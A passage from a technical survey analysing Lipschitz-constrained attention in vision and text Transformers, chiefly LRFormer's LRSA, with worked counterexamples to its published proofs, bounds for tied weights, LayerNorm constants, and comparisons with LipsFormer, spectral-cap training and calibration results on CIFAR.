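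For example, let the tokens be the numbers 4, 3 and 0, and let all weights equal 1. The queries are then also 4, 3 and 0, so $\|Q\|_F = 5$. The longest token has length 4, so the divisor is $5 \times 4 = 20$. The first token's squared distances to the three tokens are 0, 1 and 16. With $\alpha = 1$, its scores are 0, −0.05 and −0.8. The table shows what the first token receives for several values of $\alpha$.

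| $\alpha$ | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0, −0.05, −0.8 | 0.417, 0.396, 0.187 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 0, −0.5, −8 | 0.622, 0.377, 0.000 | 3.62 |
| 100 | 0, −5, −80 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 3.99 |

Setting $\alpha = 20$ would cancel the divisor and give plain L2 attention, but only for this input. If the tokens were 40, 30 and 0, the squared distances and the divisor would both be a hundred times larger, so the scores would not change, whereas plain L2 attention would give scores of 0, −100 and −1,600.

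After the last block, the network passes a special token, trained to collect information about the whole image, to the output layer. The workshop version always uses SNGP's Gaussian process as this layer, while LRFormer makes it optional. Ye and colleagues write that the Gaussian process layer "makes sure" that the model returns a uniform distribution on OOD inputs, but their formula only gives the logits and omits the variance, which pulls SNGP's predictions towards uniform.

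### What alpha trades off

Ye and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune for each model. They warn that a small value loses information and that a large one leaves the model "tending to be non-Lipschitz". The table shows the loss of information at $\alpha = 0$, where every token receives the plain average of the values, so attention cannot tell apart two inputs with the same average.

The effect of a large $\alpha$ depends on whether the query and key weights are tied. If they are, a token's score with itself is always the highest, as in tied L2 attention. A very large $\alpha$ then makes each token attend almost only to itself, as in the last row of the table, so attention passes almost no information between tokens. Useful values of $\alpha$ lie between the small and large extremes.

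$\alpha$ is also a weaker control than it seems. Multiplying the query and key matrices by 10 multiplies the squared distances by 100 but the divisor only by 10, so every score grows tenfold. A network with $\alpha = 0.1$ can therefore reproduce one with $\alpha = 1$ by learning larger weights. Weight decay discourages this, but the formula allows it. In the version of LipschitzNorm with fixed queries, by contrast, the divisor cancels the size of the query matrix completely, and no score can exceed $\alpha$. Dasoulas and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ was a good trade-off in their graph networks, but this difference means that their value doesn't carry over to LRSA.

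The number of tokens also limits how much attention weights can differ. As in LipschitzNorm, 196 queries of equal length make $\|Q\|_F$ 14 times the length of one query. With tied weights, the score between two queries is at least $-4\alpha\|W_Q\|/14$, even if they point in opposite directions, where $\|W_Q\|$ is the spectral norm. If $\alpha$ and $\|W_Q\|$ are both 1, no token can receive more than 1.33 times the weight of another. A ratio of 100 would require $\alpha\|W_Q\|$ to be about 16. Training can counteract this flattening by increasing $W_Q$.

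### The weights are not Lipschitz, but the output can be

Multiplying all the tokens by the same number leaves the scores, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged. As a result, the attention weights can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are near zero. For example, with two one-dimensional tokens $(t, 0)$ and all weights and $\alpha$ equal to 1, the score between the tokens is $-t^2/(t \cdot t) = -1$ for any positive $t$, and the first token puts a weight of 0.731 on itself. If the second token moves from 0 to $t$, the two tokens become equal, the score becomes 0, and the weight falls to 0.5. The weight has changed by 0.231 while the input moved a distance of $t$. That is a rate of 231 at $t = 0.001$, and the rate grows without bound as $t$ shrinks.

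The attention weights therefore have no Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. But the output is a sum of the values, weighted by attention, and the values shrink along with the tokens. In the same example, the first token's output moves from $0.731t$ to $t$ when the input moves a distance of $t$. That is a change of $0.269t$, so the rate is 0.269 for any $t$. A Lipschitz guarantee for LRSA therefore has to bound how fast the output changes.

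The proof that Ye and colleagues give in their supplement concerns the weights. They bound the derivative of a single score with respect to a token by

$$\frac{3\alpha\,(\|W_Q\| + \|W_K\|)^2}{\|Q\|_F}.$$

Two of the three parts come from the squared distance in the numerator and one from the longest token's length in the divisor. The softmax at most doubles this, because the derivative of a weight involves the change in one score minus the average change in all of them. The last step replaces $\|Q\|_F$ with a product of norms and arrives at

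$$\frac{6\alpha\,(\|W_Q\| + \|W_K\|)^2}{\|X\|_F\,\|W_Q\|_F}.$$

This expression contains the input $X$ and grows without limit as $X$ shrinks, so it is not a Lipschitz constant. The two-token example shows that a better proof could not remove this growth.

The last step also uses an inequality in the wrong direction. It needs $\|Q\|_F$ to be at least $\|X\|_F\|W_Q\|_F$, but since $Q = XW_Q$ and the Frobenius norm is submultiplicative, $\|Q\|_F$ is at most $\|X\|_F\|W_Q\|_F$. For example, if $W_Q$ ignores a coordinate and the tokens are nonzero only in that coordinate, $Q$ is zero but $\|X\|_F\|W_Q\|_F$ is not. A correct lower bound would replace $\|W_Q\|_F$ with the smallest singular value of $W_Q$, which is effectively zero for a single head because the head maps each token to a query with far fewer dimensions.

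The derivation also wrongly treats $\|Q\|_F$ as a constant, although the queries depend on the tokens. For the tokens $(x, 0)$ with $x > 0$, the score is $-\alpha$ for every $x$, so its true derivative is zero. The numerator contributes $-2\alpha/x$, the length of the longest token contributes $\alpha/x$, and the Frobenius norm contributes the remaining $\alpha/x$. Omitting the last part gives $-\alpha/x$. This overstates the sensitivity here, but a bound has to allow for all three parts having the same sign. The omitted part has $\|Q\|_F^2$ in its denominator, so it becomes the largest of the three when the queries are small compared with the tokens.

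The slip probably comes from the source of the divisor. Dasoulas and colleagues divide by $\|Q\|_F$ times the longest input only where $Q$ is a fixed parameter of the model, and they point out that this is not the case in a Transformer. For Transformers they use the larger divisor described earlier, which gives a whole layer with several heads a bound of

$$11\,\|W_O\|\Big(\sum_h \|W_h\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

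where $W_h$ is the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values of head $h$. LRSA uses the first divisor in the second setting, with a different score, so neither theorem covers it.

### Separate query and key matrices

A better proof would not fix these errors, because the conclusion itself can fail when the query and key matrices are separate. The formula does not specify whether $Q$ holds the queries of one head or of all heads. We assume that LRSA takes its norms per head, as LipschitzNorm does.

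Take the two tokens $(e, 1)$ and $(e, -1)$, where $e$ is a small number. Let the query matrix read off the first coordinate and the key matrix the second. Both queries are $e$, and the keys are 1 and −1. The Frobenius norm of $Q$ is $\sqrt2\,|e|$, and the longest token has a length of almost exactly 1. For either token, the gap between its scores against the first and second key is

$$S_{i1} - S_{i2} \approx \alpha\,\frac{(e+1)^2 - (e-1)^2}{\sqrt2\,|e|} = \frac{4\alpha e}{\sqrt2\,|e|} = \pm 2.83\,\alpha.$$

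The gap depends on the sign of $e$ but not on its size. With $\alpha = 1$ and the values equal to the tokens, a positive $e$ gives the first token a weight of 0.944 and makes the second coordinate of both outputs 0.888, while a negative $e$ makes that coordinate −0.888. Moving $e$ from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore moves the output 888 times as far as the input. For a move from $10^{-6}$ to $-10^{-6}$, the factor is 888,000. At $e = 0$ the formula divides by zero.

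So this version of LRSA is discontinuous even when the tokens are bounded. In that respect it is worse than the dot-product attention it replaces, which has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. For these two tokens, the second output coordinate of dot-product attention is $\tanh(e)$, whose slope never exceeds 1.

Computing $\|Q\|_F$ over all heads would avoid the jump if the combined query matrix is square and has full rank, because $Q$ is then zero only when every token is zero. The constant would still grow as the smallest singular value of that matrix shrinks. Real inputs may never come near the jump, because in a head with 196 tokens and queries of 64 numbers, all 12,544 numbers would have to be close to zero at once. The failure is therefore improbable, but a guarantee is supposed to cover improbable inputs, and LRFormer is meant to be useful on unfamiliar images.

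Tying the query and key weights removes the problem. If both matrices select the first coordinate, the two tokens above have identical queries and keys, so all the distances are zero and the output passes smoothly through $(0, 0)$ as $e$ changes sign. The workshop version of the paper by Ye and colleagues ties the weights, with $K = Q$ given in the caption to its model diagram, but the formula in the later paper's supplement has separate matrices.

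The parameter counts suggest that the trained models were tied in both cases. A standard 12-layer vision Transformer of width 384 has about 21.7 million parameters before its output layer. Removing one 384-by-384 matrix and its bias from each layer leaves 19.9 million, the figure both papers give for their main model. If so, the experiments tested a better-behaved layer than the one in the proof.

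### From weights to output

To bound a whole block, Ye and colleagues use their constant for the attention weights as if it applied to the attention output. The two are different quantities. When the input changes slightly, the output changes for two reasons:

$$d(PV) = P\,dV + dP\,V.$$

The first term is the change in the values, which the constant for the weights does not include. The second term multiplies the change in the weights by the values, which can be large.

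When $\alpha = 0$, the attention weights never change, so their Lipschitz constant is zero. But the output is the average of the values, which can still change. If every token moves by the same vector, the output moves by that vector times $W_V$, so a bound of zero on the output is wrong.

The same argument shows that $\alpha$ cannot make attention a contraction. In the tied layer, when all the tokens are equal, every distance is zero and each token receives the same value vector, whatever $\alpha$ is. Shifting all the tokens by the same vector then changes each token's output by up to $\|W_V\|$ times the size of the shift. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least $\|W_V\|$, which can grow above 1 during training.

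The workshop paper describes the divisor as "a theoretical lower bound of the Lipschitz constant", which is the wrong kind of bound for limiting that constant. Dividing a map by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant makes the constant at most 1, but dividing by a lower bound can leave it anywhere above 1. Kim and colleagues also divide the attention output, which shrinks it, whereas LRSA divides the scores before the softmax, which makes the weights more even but leaves each output an average of the full-size values.

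### A bound for the tied layer

With tied weights, the calculation can be repaired. Write $M$ for the length of the longest token and suppose that the input changes by a small amount $dX$. Two different queries are never further apart than $\sqrt2\,\|Q\|_F$, because the squared lengths of both are part of $\|Q\|_F^2$. This inequality replaces the faulty step, and each score then changes by at most the sum of three parts:

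- The squared distance in the numerator contributes at most $4\alpha\|W_Q\|\,\|dX\|/M$.
- The Frobenius norm, which the original proof held fixed, contributes at most $2\alpha\|W_Q\|\,\|dX\|/M$.
- The length of the longest token contributes at most $2\sqrt2\,\alpha\|W_Q\|\,\|dX\|/M$.

Together these come to less than $9\alpha\|W_Q\|\,\|dX\|/M$. The factor $1/M$ is the growth near zero that prevents the weights from being Lipschitz. In the output, changes in the scores are multiplied by the spread of the values under the attention weights, which is at most $\|W_V\|M$. The two factors of $M$ cancel. Adding the change in the values and summing over $n$ tokens gives

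$$\mathrm{Lip}_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|W_V\|\,\big(1 + 9\alpha\|W_Q\|\big)$$

for one head. For several heads, one takes the square root of the sum of their squared bounds and multiplies by $\|W_O\|$.

The bound does not depend on the length of the token vectors, so the tied layer is Lipschitz on the whole input space, unlike dot-product attention. For 196 tokens, with $\alpha$ and both norms equal to 1, the bound is 140, compared with the 189 found earlier for L2 attention. The true constant may be much lower, since the derivation assumes the worst case separately for each token.

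LRSA also has an advantage over tied L2 attention because it does not need an extra linear map to stay Lipschitz. In the earlier example with tokens $(0, 0)$, $(1, s)$ and $(-1, -s)$, the output of L2 attention without that map changed at a rate of about $0.85s$. In LRSA, the divisor includes the length of the longest token, here about $s$, which slows the change in the weights by the same factor. The rate therefore settles at about $0.94\alpha$ as $s$ grows. This lets the layer pass on features that it does not use to choose where to attend.

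### The LayerNorm constant

LRFormer keeps LayerNorm, so a guarantee for a block has to include it. In their supplement, Ye and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by

$$\frac{d\,\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a token, and $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are LayerNorm's learned scale and smoothing constant. The derivation follows the one by Kim and colleagues and uses the infinity norm. Ye and colleagues do not give the width or $\epsilon$ of the models they trained on CIFAR. With the width of 384 that the parameter count suggests, an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, which is common in vision Transformers, and a scale of 1, the bound is $384 \times 1{,}000 = 384{,}000$ for a single LayerNorm.

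Much of this comes from the proof. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the Euclidean norm of the derivative of LayerNorm without a learned scale by $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the token's entries. This bound is at most 1,000 for the same $\epsilon$. A matrix's infinity norm is at most $\sqrt{384}$, or 19.6, times its Euclidean norm, so the constant in the original infinity norm is at most about 19,600, roughly a twentieth of the published figure.

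Only tokens whose entries are nearly identical reach even 1,000, however large those entries are. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of the vector $(100, 100, 100)$. For a token with a variance of 1, the limit on the derivative is 1. Because LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, the token with the smallest variance determines the worst case for the whole input.

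A bound that must hold everywhere has to cover inputs whose features barely vary. This is one reason some later designs remove LayerNorm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), for instance, removes it so that every operation in the network is Lipschitz continuous.

### Why the block is not bi-Lipschitz

The lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition fails because each LRFormer block ends with LayerNorm, whose output is bounded regardless of how attention is computed. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that no entry of a normalised token exceeds $\sqrt d$ in size. The token's Euclidean length has the same limit, because its squared entries average at most 1.

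For $d = 384$, a scale of 1 and any shift, two normalised tokens are at most $2\sqrt{384}$, or 39.2, apart. Two complete outputs of 196 tokens are at most 14 times that distance apart, or 549. The inputs can be any distance apart. If they are a million apart, the ratio of output distance to input distance is at most 0.00055, and it falls towards zero as the inputs move further apart. So no positive $L_1$ can satisfy the condition on unbounded inputs, whichever attention layer the block contains.

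Even if the inputs are restricted to a bounded region, LayerNorm removes each token's mean, so some small changes to the input barely affect the block's output.

The argument about bounded outputs depends on where LayerNorm is placed. The workshop version describes everything outside the attention module as identical to a standard vision Transformer, which applies LayerNorm before the attention and the MLP. LayerNorm then does not bound the output of a single block. But standard vision Transformers also apply LayerNorm after the last block, so the representation that reaches the output layer is still bounded.

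A weaker claim would cover only the inputs that a block actually receives. From the second block onwards, these are outputs of LayerNorm, which lie in a smaller set that may exclude the changes LayerNorm erases. A positive lower bound is possible on that set, but LRSA does not ensure one. If $W_V$ is minus the identity and all the tokens are equal, attention cancels the residual connection exactly, as it did with the dot product. LayerNorm then receives a zero vector for every token, so the block gives the same output for all such inputs.

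Such cancellation could not happen if attention were a contraction. For 196 tokens and $\alpha\|W_Q\| = 1$, the bound for the tied layer guarantees a contraction if $\|W_V\|$ is below 1/140. With $\|W_V\|$ that small, attention would add very little to each token.

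## Bounding the whole network

A Lipschitz attention layer supplies one bounded factor in a long product. Leave LayerNorm aside, and let the attention and MLP branches of a block have Lipschitz constants $L_a$ and $L_m$. Each branch has a residual connection, so the block's constant is at most

$$(1 + L_a)(1 + L_m).$$

If the attention and MLP branches both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for twelve blocks is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. If the attention branches contributed nothing, the MLPs would still give a bound of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. If attention instead has the bound of 140 for tied LRSA and the MLP constant stays at 1, the bound for twelve blocks exceeds $10^{29}$.

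A useful bound therefore also requires controlling the weight matrices, normalisation layers and residual connections. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, mostly to stabilise training or resist adversarial inputs.

### Spectral normalisation of a Transformer

Spectral normalisation is the simplest way to control the weights, but *ViTGAN* (2021) reports that it made a Transformer train very slowly. ViTGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A Lipschitz discriminator helps keep training stable, so ViTGAN's discriminator uses tied L2 attention and normalised weights.

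They suspect that the small constants of the MLPs push all the tokens towards multiples of a single vector. A simpler effect that may also contribute is the shrinking of typical vectors. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, and typical vectors stretch less. A large square matrix of independent random entries, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, has a largest singular value of about 2. Dividing the matrix by that value makes it halve the length of typical vectors, so a branch with two such matrices shrinks its typical output to a quarter, while the residual connection passes its input on at full size. Halving the query matrix in L2 attention also divides every squared distance by four, which flattens the attention weights.

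The fix multiplies each normalised matrix by the spectral norm it had at the start of training:

$$\bar W = \sigma(W_{\text{init}})\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

| Discriminator's attention | Standard normalisation | Rescaled normalisation |
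|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 10.2 | 8.51 |
| L2, tied weights | 168 | 8.36 |

Once the scale was right, the choice of attention made little difference. The fix also means that the Lipschitz bound may not be small, because each matrix keeps its initial norm instead of having a norm of 1. For example, an MLP branch whose two matrices have norms of 2 can have a Lipschitz constant of about 4.5. *ViTGAN* measures only image quality, not calibration.

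### LipsFormer beyond its attention

Qi and colleagues, who proposed the cosine attention described earlier, also changed the rest of the block. They replaced LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's $D$ entries, multiplies the result by $D/(D-1)$, and then applies a learned scale and shift. CenterNorm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with a scale of 1 its Lipschitz constant is $D/(D-1)$, or about 1.003 for 384 entries. But like LayerNorm, it removes each token's mean, so it has no positive lower Lipschitz bound.

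They also put a learned weight $\alpha$ on each residual branch, which then computes $x + \alpha f(x)$. If there are $N$ branches with constants of at most $\kappa$, and $\alpha = 1/N$, then

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\kappa}{N}\Big)^N \le e^{\kappa}.$$

With 24 branches and $\kappa = 1$, the left side is 2.66, compared with 17 million for unweighted branches. The bound no longer explodes with depth, but it does if any one layer has a large constant, since $e^\kappa$ is 22,026 at $\kappa = 10$.

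Spectral initialisation divides each random matrix by its largest singular value to keep $\kappa$ small at the start. Training can then change both the matrices and $\alpha$, and the published experiments don't constrain either, so the guarantee covers only the untrained network. Even in the untrained network, the experiments depart from the theorem, which requires an $\alpha$ of at most 0.04 for the smallest model, with its 25 blocks. The best results came from an $\alpha$ of 0.2, and training diverged at 0.4.

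Without learning-rate warm-up, that model reached 83.5% on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for CSwin, the Transformer it modifies. A version based on Swin reached 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for Swin itself. The Lipschitz property may not explain these gains, because LipsFormer also adds convolutions to every block. In shorter training runs, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, more than the lead over CSwin. CenterNorm raised accuracy by 1.3 points over no normalisation, and with LayerNorm the network failed to converge. Spectral initialisation did no better than a standard method. The comparisons cover accuracy and stability but not calibration.

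### Capping the weights at every step

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025), mentioned earlier for removing LayerNorm, enforces the bound throughout training. It relies on Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of a weight update roughly equal, at a size set by the learning rate $\eta$. One step can therefore raise a matrix's spectral norm by at most $\eta$. The more common optimiser AdamW has no such limit.

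With Muon, even ordinary weight decay strictly bounds the norm of a weight matrix. A step with learning rate $\eta$ adds at most $\eta$ to the norm, while decay at rate $\lambda$ removes $\lambda\eta w$ from a norm of $w$. These amounts are equal at $w = 1/\lambda$, so a matrix that starts below this norm stays below it. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound is 10.

Decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, though, and only the largest ones need to shrink. The researchers' alternative, called spectral soft cap, passes the matrix through two polynomials after each step:

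$$p_1(x) = x - \alpha x^3, \qquad p_2(x) = x + \alpha x^3.$$

For a matrix, the cube is $WW^\top W$, which cubes every singular value and leaves the singular vectors alone. This avoids the slow computation of the singular values themselves. The cubic terms nearly cancel for small values:

$$p_2(p_1(x)) = x - 3\alpha^2x^5 + 3\alpha^3x^7 - \alpha^4x^9.$$

Suppose the cap is 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, so a step can raise a singular value from 1 to 1.05. The smallest $\alpha$ that brings it back to 1 is about 0.122. The same operation lowers a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.4986, whereas dividing the whole matrix by 1.05 would lower it to 0.476.

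Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product in attention. They can do so because they cap the word vectors that enter the network, and the caps on the weights then limit how large a token can become in any later layer. On that bounded region dot-product attention has a finite constant. They replace each residual connection by the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

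which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. They measure a token by the root mean square of its entries and an input by its largest token, so their bounds are not directly comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

On Shakespeare's text, a Transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. The next table covers models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. These models choose among tens of thousands of word pieces, which is much harder than choosing among a few dozen characters.

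| Model | Upper bound | Accuracy | NLL | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Capped at 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer, rebuilt for text | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The tightest model may do badly partly because its attention cannot concentrate on a few tokens. It divides the attention scores by the dimension $d$ of a key vector instead of by $\sqrt d$. With caps of 1, every score then lies between −1 and 1, so no token can receive more than 7.4 times the weight of another, and none of 1,000 tokens can receive more than about 0.7% of the attention.

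The bounds are slightly too low because the researchers correct for GELU's maximum slope of 1.129 twice. They divide GELU by 1.129, which reduces its maximum slope to 1, and then also divide the MLP's constant by 1.129. Fixing this raises the bound of 10 by at most about 6%. Their fast version of spectral normalisation also let weight norms exceed the caps by around 10%.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

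A rough reconstruction shows where the number comes from. If every matrix reaches its cap $\sigma$ and the tokens entering an attention branch can have size $s$, the branch's constant can reach $\sigma^4s^2$. With $\sigma = 16$, tokens can also grow 47-fold in every layer in the worst case, so $s$ could be about $2 \times 10^{18}$ by the twelfth layer. Multiplying through the network gives roughly $10^{274}$, compared with the $10^{264}$ that Newhouse and colleagues report. The same calculation with caps of 8 gives $10^{137}$, compared with their $10^{134}$ for spectral normalisation.

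Most of those powers of ten come from squaring token sizes that never occur. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any activation was 160. If no entry of the output exceeds 160 in size, no entry can differ by more than 320 between two inputs. The bound of $10^{264}$ gives a tighter limit only for inputs less than about $3 \times 10^{-262}$ apart, which is far smaller than the gap of about $10^{-16}$ between neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1.

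The figure for LipsFormer is also loose because it uses the published bound on cosine attention. For 128 tokens, the sharper bound derived earlier is about 2,500 times lower. Over twelve attention layers, using it would reduce the figure of roughly 10^130 by a factor of about 10^40. However, Newhouse and colleagues used 128, the size of an attention head, as the number of tokens in the formula, so the figure would be higher for texts of more than 128 tokens.

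A huge upper bound is thus compatible with both a network whose output barely changes with its input and one whose output changes sharply. Small activations don't determine which it is, because a function with small outputs can still change quickly. Finding out would require measuring the local constant on real inputs, as Castin and colleagues did for single attention layers.

Newhouse and colleagues did not measure ECE. Their largest model matches the baseline in accuracy and NLL, which gives no sign that its probabilities are better or worse. Their most relevant evidence comes from two small CIFAR-10 MLPs, which have no attention. Both classified about 45% of images correctly, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The MLP with the lower bound gave the true class a lower average probability on clean images, and that probability fell more slowly as an attacker altered the images.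 Since the two were about equally accurate, this suggests that the MLP with the lower bound was less confident. The comparison does not include the probability of the predicted class, so it doesn't show whether that MLP's confidence was also closer to 45%.

Even a tight bound would not make a model's confidence justified. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

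### Layers that never expand distances

Instead of capping an ordinary layer, one can choose a layer whose form rules out expansion. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, treat each layer as a step downhill on a convex function. Their version of the MLP is

$$F(x) = x - \tau\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The layer's derivative is $I - \tau W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Its eigenvalues lie between $1 - \tau\|W\|^2$ and 1. If $\tau$ is at most $2/\|W\|^2$, they all lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. In an ordinary residual layer, the branch's output can change in the same direction as its input, so the layer's bound is $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f)$. The minus sign and the reuse of $W$ prevent that here.

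The attention layer follows the same pattern. For a query token $x$ and context tokens $y_j$, it computes

$$x - \eta \sum_j P_j\,A y_j, \qquad P_j = \frac{\exp(x \cdot A y_j)}{\sum_l \exp(x \cdot A y_l)},$$

so a single matrix $A$ determines both the scores and the values. The derivative with respect to $x$ is the identity minus $\eta$ times the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. This is the same covariance that makes ordinary dot-product attention non-Lipschitz. It cannot exceed the largest $\|Ay_j\|^2$, so a step size of at most 2 divided by that number makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in $x$.

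In the example $(0, s, -s)$, with the context fixed and $A = 1$, the largest permitted step is $\eta = 2/s^2$. With this step, the derivative at the first token is $-\tfrac13$ for every $s$, but attention can move the token by at most $2/s$, which is 0.02 at $s = 100$.

This guarantee applies only when the context is fixed. In self-attention, every token is also part of the context, and the Lipschitz constant for changes in the context is finite but can grow with depth and with the size of the input region. The layers also do not preserve distances. For example, with $W = \tau = 1$ and $b = 0$, the MLP returns $\min(0, x)$, which maps every positive input to zero.

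Despite these tight constraints, networks built from these layers remain expressive in one sense. Furuya and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any real-valued function on a closed and bounded region that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, as closely as desired everywhere on that region. The approximating network obeys the same two limits and works for any number of tokens.

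The proof uses two facts. The networks can take any two values at any two inputs, as long as the values differ by less than the limits allow, and the maximum or minimum of two such networks is another network of the same kind. One can therefore match the target at pairs of points and combine the resulting networks with maxima and minima until the combination fits the target everywhere.

The theorem gives no bound on the size of the network, and it covers only functions with a single output, so it does not apply to a full set of logits. It also allows linear maps before and after the layers with no limit on their norms. A network trained in the same form is not guaranteed to meet the Lipschitz limits that the approximating network meets. The paper is theoretical and does not address calibration.

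### Too little confidence on long inputs

A low Lipschitz bound is easy to reach if confidence does not matter. Dividing all logits by $L$ makes any $L$-Lipschitz classifier 1-Lipschitz without changing which classes it predicts, but it does change the probabilities. For example, dividing the logits (2, 1, 0) by 10 lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.367. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would be badly underconfident with top probabilities that low.

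Standard Transformers can have this problem too, when the answer depends on one token in a long input. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one of $n$ input symbols changes the final output of a softmax-attention network by at most a constant divided by $n$. If all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, no token can receive more than

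$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

of the attention. For $A = 2$ this is 0.55 with 100 tokens and 0.0055 with 10,000. An induction over the layers carries the limit through to the output. The written proof omits the change in the attention weights themselves, but for the other tokens this also has an effect of order $1/n$, so the result stands.

Suppose that changing one symbol reverses the right answer, and that the change moves the gap between two logits by at most $c/n$. A classifier that gets both inputs right must have gaps of opposite sign, so neither gap can exceed $c/n$, and

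$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c/n}}.$$

With $c = 100$, the limit is 0.73 for 100 symbols and 0.5025 for 10,000. Hahn draws the conclusion for cross-entropy, not ECE, and cautions that it is asymptotic in input length. Since $c$ depends on the weights and the number of layers, real models may avoid the problem at the input lengths used in practice.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that low confidence need not mean wrong answers. One of their tasks is to decide whether a string of bits starts with a 1. They built a Transformer by hand that is always right, with a logit of

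$$\pm\frac12\cdot\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly attention favours the first bit. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, its confidence is 0.5003. They measured accuracy and cross-entropy, but the ECE follows directly: a model that is always right at a confidence of about one half has an ECE of about 0.5, all of it underconfidence.

Their first remedy is LayerNorm. Without its smoothing constant $\epsilon$, LayerNorm turns the vector $(s, -s)$ into $(1, -1)$ for any positive $s$, however small, and the output layer can then scale this vector up to reach any confidence. This works because LayerNorm without $\epsilon$ is not Lipschitz, so Hahn's result does not apply. The remedy also gives every string the same confidence, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

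With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, LayerNorm is Lipschitz again. It raises the value of 0.0014 from the last example to 0.39, but at $n = 100{,}000$ it yields only 0.004. In their tests, too, LayerNorm with a positive $\epsilon$ lowered the cross-entropy, which still rose towards chance as the strings grew longer. Here, a correct model can be confident because of the steep slope that designers of Lipschitz networks try to remove.

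The other remedy multiplies the attention scores by $\log n$. With $c = 1$, the first bit receives a weight of $n/(2n-1)$, which stays above one half at every length. Ordinary Transformers trained on strings of about 10 bits did little better than guessing on strings of 1,000, while those with the scaling were right every time, with a loss near zero. In translation from English to Vietnamese, the scaling raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on short sentences and tested on long ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences matched in length.

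LipschitzNorm and LRSA flatten attention on long inputs because their divisors grow with the number of tokens. An image classifier with LRSA can learn larger weights to compensate, because its number of patches is fixed. A text model could not compensate this way for inputs much longer than its training examples.

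## What the LRFormer experiments measured

Unlike the other Lipschitz Transformers described so far, LRFormer comes with calibration measurements. In 2023, Ye and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reported lower ECE and NLL than any other single network they listed. That comparison cannot show what the attention layer contributed, because the other networks were convolutional and trained by other groups. Their smaller tests are more informative because they compare Transformers with each other.

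### The headline results

The main model has 12 layers and 19.9 million parameters. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so the researchers enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels and cut them into 16-pixel patches, each just over two original pixels wide. To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, they used SVHN and whichever CIFAR set the model had not trained on. The other CIFAR set is harder to detect because both CIFAR sets contain photographs of animals and vehicles.

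| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LRFormer | 97.2% | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.993 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.138 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten-network ensemble | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.158 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100 | LRFormer | 85.2% | 0.018 | 0.538 | 0.955 | 0.777 |
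| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 79.9% | 0.025 | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten-network ensemble | 80.2% | 0.021 | 0.666 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 79.8% | 0.085 | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.745 |

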